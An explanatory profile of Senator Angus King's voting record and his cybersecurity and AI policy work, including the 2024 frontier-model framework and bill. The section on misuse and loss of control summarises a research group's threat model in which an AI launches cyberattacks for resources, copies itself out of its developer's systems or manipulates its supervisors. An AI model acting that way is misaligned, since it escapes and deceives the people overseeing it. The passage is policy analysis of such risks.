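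King's clearest recent break with the Democratic leadership came during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. He voted for the Republicans' temporary funding bill from the start, and in November he was one of eight members of the Democratic caucus whose votes ended the shutdown. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, voted against the deal.

But King has supported the Democrats in some of their most important fights. In 2013 he voted with them to end the filibuster for most presidential nominees, so a simple majority could confirm them instead of 60 senators. The change helped Obama, but the vote is weak evidence of party loyalty because King had campaigned on making the Senate work and had pointed out that the Constitution contains no 60-vote rule.

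King opposed the 2017 Republican tax law partly because it would add $1 trillion to deficits over ten years, and partly because Republicans were pushing it through without hearings. "The Bangor City Council would not amend the leash law using this process," he said. His motion to send the bill back to committee failed on a party-line vote.

### Schumer and the next Congress

The Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader. Sanders refused to support Schumer (PBS News, *'The time is now for change.' Bernie Sanders won't support Schumer*, 2026). Two days later King endorsed Schumer, calling him one of the main architects of the party's victory.

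Union members and activists took a petition to King's office from more than 1,800 Mainers asking him to vote for Van Hollen. King went uninvited to a protest against Schumer in Brunswick to defend his choice. Kail (2026), in *Angus King's support for Chuck Schumer makes him Maine progressives' new target*, described him as the most visible face of the party establishment that many Democrats wanted to replace. Schumer won the closed vote on December 1.

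King explained his support for Schumer in a letter to a constituent, quoted in Raw Story's *Pro-Schumer senator brushes off constituents’ fury with baffling message* (2026). He credited Schumer with recruiting several winning candidates and raising more than $400 million, and he thought the next two years were too important to leave to "someone new to the job". He said he was "surprised and a little puzzled by the vehemence of some" of his critics. They were angry partly about Israel, because Van Hollen wanted to restrict military aid and Schumer had defended it. King replied that Schumer had never complained about King's votes to cut off offensive weapons for Israel.

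The episode is not clear evidence for or against King's independence. He resisted strong pressure from Democratic voters in Maine, but he did so to keep the party's leader in place, and in his letter he argued about recruiting and fundraising as a party loyalist would. The Senate's other independent took the opposite position.

Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Collins will leave after losing to Troy Jackson, a Democrat whose win *Maine union leader says Troy Jackson is likely to back Chuck Schumer's challenger* (Kail, 2026) called an upset. King will become Maine's senior senator, a title that reflects length of service and carries little formal power. The state will lose Collins's position as chair of Appropriations, and King will no longer be able to argue that he balances a Republican colleague, since both senators will caucus with the Democrats. That caucus will again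 choose the committee chairs, and King, as ranking member on the Strategic Forces and National Parks subcommittees, is well placed to regain the two subcommittee chairs he held before 2025.

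## How did he come to work on cybersecurity and AI, and what has he proposed?

King's work on AI policy grew out of his work on protecting the power grid. In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of Ukraine's electricity network and cut power to more than 225,000 people. King, who had worked in the energy business, wrote the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act with Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican who served with him on the Intelligence Committee. The bill got a committee hearing but did not pass, and they reintroduced it in the next Congress on January 10, 2017.

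### A manual backstop for the grid

King and Risch took the idea partly from Ukraine, where the grid's reliance on manual equipment had limited the damage. Crews there could work the grid by hand when the computers were compromised. Automated controls are more exposed because a hacker may be able to reach them over the same networks that operators use.

The bill aimed to find places where an analogue device or a human operator could replace or back up a digital control. An attacker can't operate a switch from abroad if it has no connection to a computer, and would have to reach the equipment in person. King's office called this a "retro" approach in *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017).

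The bill set up a two-year pilot programme in which the national laboratories would look for weaknesses and test ways to isolate the most critical systems. A working group of officials and energy companies would then turn the results into a national strategy. The bill did not require utilities to install anything, and the programme covered only facilities where an attack could cause catastrophic regional or national harm. That limit was sensible because utilities had automated their controls to save labour and react faster, and would lose some of those benefits by going back to manual controls.

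The House passed its version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in July 2019 as part of an intelligence bill, according to *House Passes King-Risch Bill to Protect Electric Grid* (2019), from Senator Jim Risch's office. The measure became law that December as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, as Daily Energy Insider reported in *Sens. King, Risch applaud passage of Securing Energy Infrastructure Act*. A small security bill can wait years for its own vote, but Congress passes a defence act every year, and King sat on the Armed Services Committee.

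### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

An earlier defence act, for fiscal 2019, had already led to a bigger job for King as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, with Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin. The act created the commission to agree on a strategy for defending the country against serious cyberattacks, as King, Gallagher and colleagues (2020) told a House subcommittee in *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. The commission started work in April 2019 and published its main report in March 2020. Its name refers to Project Solarium, a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union.

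Congress told the commission to consider several strategies, including deterrence, international norms and "persistent engagement", which means continually confronting hostile hackers instead of waiting for them to strike. The commission recommended combining all three, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on its report.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission called its strategy "layered cyber deterrence". Its *CSC Executive Summary* describes the goal as becoming "a hard target, a good ally, and a bad enemy". GovCIO Media's *What You Need to Know About the Cybersecurity Solarium Commission Report* lists the layers as shaping behaviour, denying benefits and imposing costs. The United States would work with allies to establish rules of acceptable conduct. It would make its networks harder to break into and quicker to recover, so that attackers gained little. It would also identify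 and punish those who attacked anyway.

The commission's best-known recommendation was a National Cyber Director, a White House official who advises the president and coordinates the agencies that handle cybersecurity. Congress created the post in the defence act for fiscal 2021. The same act required a plan for restarting the economy after a major disruption, an idea the commission had modelled on Cold War plans for keeping the government running after a nuclear strike. In 2022 Congress adopted another of the commission's proposals, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks.

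The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that Congress and the executive branch had carried out 80 per cent of the commission's 82 original recommendations by March 2025 (FDD, 2025). The commission's executive director, Mark Montgomery, works there, so this is partly a self-assessment. The count also gives a minor study the same weight as a new White House office. It is still a good record for a commission, likely in part because the commission wrote many of its proposals as draft legislation and both chairmen sat on committees that could put them into the defence bill.

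Progress since then has been less secure. In an October report from FDD (2025), King, who is listed as an adviser, and Montgomery urged the government to protect the gains of the previous five years and wrote that the parties would have to rebuild their agreement on cybersecurity.

### The 2024 framework for frontier models

King warned in 2018 that "deep fakes", realistic fabricated videos, would become a serious problem, according to the Press Herald. His most detailed proposals on AI came in 2024 and dealt with weapons.

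On April 16, 2024, King joined Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) in writing to Schumer and the colleagues leading the Senate's work on AI. They asked that any broad AI law guard against the extreme risks of AI being used to help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. King's office published the full letter in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

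The senators accepted that a determined person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a single tool gathering it for people with no expertise. In one test they cited, a chatbot produced instructions for a dirty bomb. The test's author noted that the first answers contained widely available information, but that further questions produced more precise estimates and recommendations.

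According to a two-page summary reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the rules would cover only models trained using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The models would also have to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators said that such models were "still yet to be developed", so the framework would not have covered the chatbots available at the time.

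Oversight would begin with companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power, which would have to vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft.

They would then need a licence to release it. The government would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were good enough, and it could issue different kinds of licence. It might let a developer publish a low-risk model as open source, for anyone to download and modify, but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

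The senators left open who would do this. They suggested the Commerce Department, which had experts on technical standards and export controls, or the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and handles nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency, or a coordinating body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies. In each case, the staff would include weapons specialists and AI engineers.

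IBM opposed the licence, telling lawmakers that the country did not need one and that courts should instead hold developers and users liable for harm, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies after the damage is done, so it is poorly suited to biological or nuclear attacks. Romney doubted that the proposal would become law in 2024, "because we move as slow as molasses".

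### Misuse and loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the framework "an excellent first step" in a response to Romney's office that May, but objected that it covered people misusing AI and left out the risk of losing control of the AI itself (MIRI, 2024). A capable model might act in ways its developers had not intended even when its users meant well. MIRI's examples included a model that launched a cyberattack to get more resources, copied itself out of its developer's systems, or manipulated the people supervising it.

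This affects when the government should test models. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually has to get access to it first, so testing before release can catch much of that danger. But a model that escapes control could do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. MIRI therefore wanted tests for autonomous behaviour during development as well as before release, and wanted outside auditors to carry out some of them. It admitted that such tests would be hard to design because nobody knew how to measure everything a model could do.

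MIRI also expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power and escape the rules. The senators had planned to review the threshold regularly, which would help only if the government could change it quickly.

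The senators said they kept the framework narrow to put national security first, keep American companies ahead of foreign rivals and avoid rules that would shut out new firms. They also said it would add to work on other risks, listing disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but not loss of control. These reasons explain why they left social harms to other bills, but they do not address MIRI's concern about loss of control, which was also a catastrophic risk from the same few models. The framework's security rules would have helped a little with that risk, since measures against theft can also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

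On July 22, 2024, King and three other senators joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in signing a broader letter to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, according to *Angus King Signs Onto Letter Probing OpenAI Over Safety Concerns* (Tomic, 2024). Whistleblowers had accused the company of using illegal agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. The senators asked how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, whether it would refrain from enforcing the agreements, and how it protected its models from theft. They also asked it to let federal agencies test its next model before release. OpenAI replied publicly that it took safety "very seriously" and would keep working with policymakers.

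### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney introduced a bill based on the framework on December 19, 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as co-sponsors. The bill added radiological threats, such as dirty bombs, to the framework's original four. It also specified who would be in charge, proposing an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary.

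The text of the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) sets out how a review would work:

1. The office designs a standard evaluation, and the developer uses it to test its own model.
2. The developer sends the results to the office and gives notice that it plans to release the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days. It judges the danger against a baseline, meaning what a person could do without the model.
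4. If the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, the under secretary may prohibit the release. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies that broke other parts of the law would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill also required owners of the largest data centres, those capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, to report the centres' locations. A centre of that size could reach the training threshold in about 12 days at full speed. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers, and developers would have to meet federal cybersecurity standards.

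This system was lighter than the one in the framework. Instead of needing a licence, developers could release a model unless the office prohibited it. The office would not have to review every model, and the bill does not expressly require developers to wait during a review, though the commerce secretary could set timelines. King's office wrote in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". That phrase does not appear in the bill, but it fairly describes how the system would have worked.

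The sponsors did not adopt MIRI's main recommendation. The bill allowed the office to require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Cyber risks might have included a model hacking other computers on its own, but not one deceiving its supervisors. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it as a safeguard against both misuse and "misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*), but the text mostly addresses misuse. Changing the 10^26 threshold would also have been slow, since the commerce secretary could only recommend a new definition to Congress every two years.

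The bill went to the Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, only 15 days after Romney introduced it. Romney, its lead sponsor, left the Senate the same day. He had said he hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" with the incoming Trump administration.

King's statements about the framework and the bill are much less detailed than the documents he signed. In April he said the country should be "moving carefully, warily, and thoughtfully into an Artificial Intelligence future" and should stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology. In December his office issued nearly the same statement with the bill's name added. He co-sponsored Romney's bill, but neither statement shows which parts he shaped or what he thought about loss of control.

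### Limits on the government's own AI

King spoke more freely in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded unrestricted use and threatened to end the company's $200 million contract.

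King sided with Anthropic, telling Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable* that the company was asking for "some limitations on the use that I think are common sense". His main concern was domestic surveillance. He said AI had "the potential to turn us into a police state" if the government combined it with tax, Social Security and health records and the ability to identify people. He cited reports from Maine that immigration agents had told bystanders they would be put in a terrorist database, which their agency denies having. He said Congress was doing nothing because it was "stymied by the complexity of it".

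The 2024 proposals would have had the government protect the public from terrorists and foreign states that misused AI. King was now worried about misuse by the government itself, which the review office could not have prevented.

He also uses AI himself. During a hearing in April 2026, he asked Claude on his phone about wind and solar capacity before questioning Chris Wright, the energy secretary, about cancelled renewable projects. He also uses AI to prepare for hearings, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*. "I use it all the time," he said. He trusted it for data but thought "you have to be careful with it" on analysis. Chatbots can get figures wrong too. Schatz, who uses AI to analyse funding requests, told NOTUS that it was wrong more often than people were.

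### The 2026 defence bill

In June 2026 the Armed Services Committee put rules for military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Most of the language came from a bill by Reed and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they chose their targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

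The committee's draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and told it to prepare, with security standards, for the large-scale use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own (Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026)). The draft was less specific about domestic surveillance, the danger King had stressed in February, than proposals from several other Democrats were.

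The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on June 10. All 27 members voted, and King is not among the nine opponents named in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), so he must have supported it. His vote is weak evidence of his views on AI, because the bill authorised $1.14 trillion in spending. His office's *King Asserts Role on Armed Services Committee to Support Maine Economy* (2026) lists provisions he backed, including more aid for Ukraine and a second destroyer that Bath Iron Works could compete to build, but none on AI.

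On July 14 he voted against bringing the same bill to the Senate floor. The motion got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Every member of the Democratic caucus who voted, including Reed and Coons, also voted no, so his vote does not suggest that he had turned against the AI rules.

### The autumn of 2026

AI had become an issue in Maine's Senate race by September 2026, when the state's politicians responded to new warnings about the technology. Kail (2026) reported in *How Susan Collins and other Maine politicians are responding* that Collins had called for more federal oversight, while her Democratic challenger had gone further and treated AI as a matter of protecting workers. In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee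 on it, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A search found no statement from King on the September warnings or that autumn's regulatory bills, though he may have made one.
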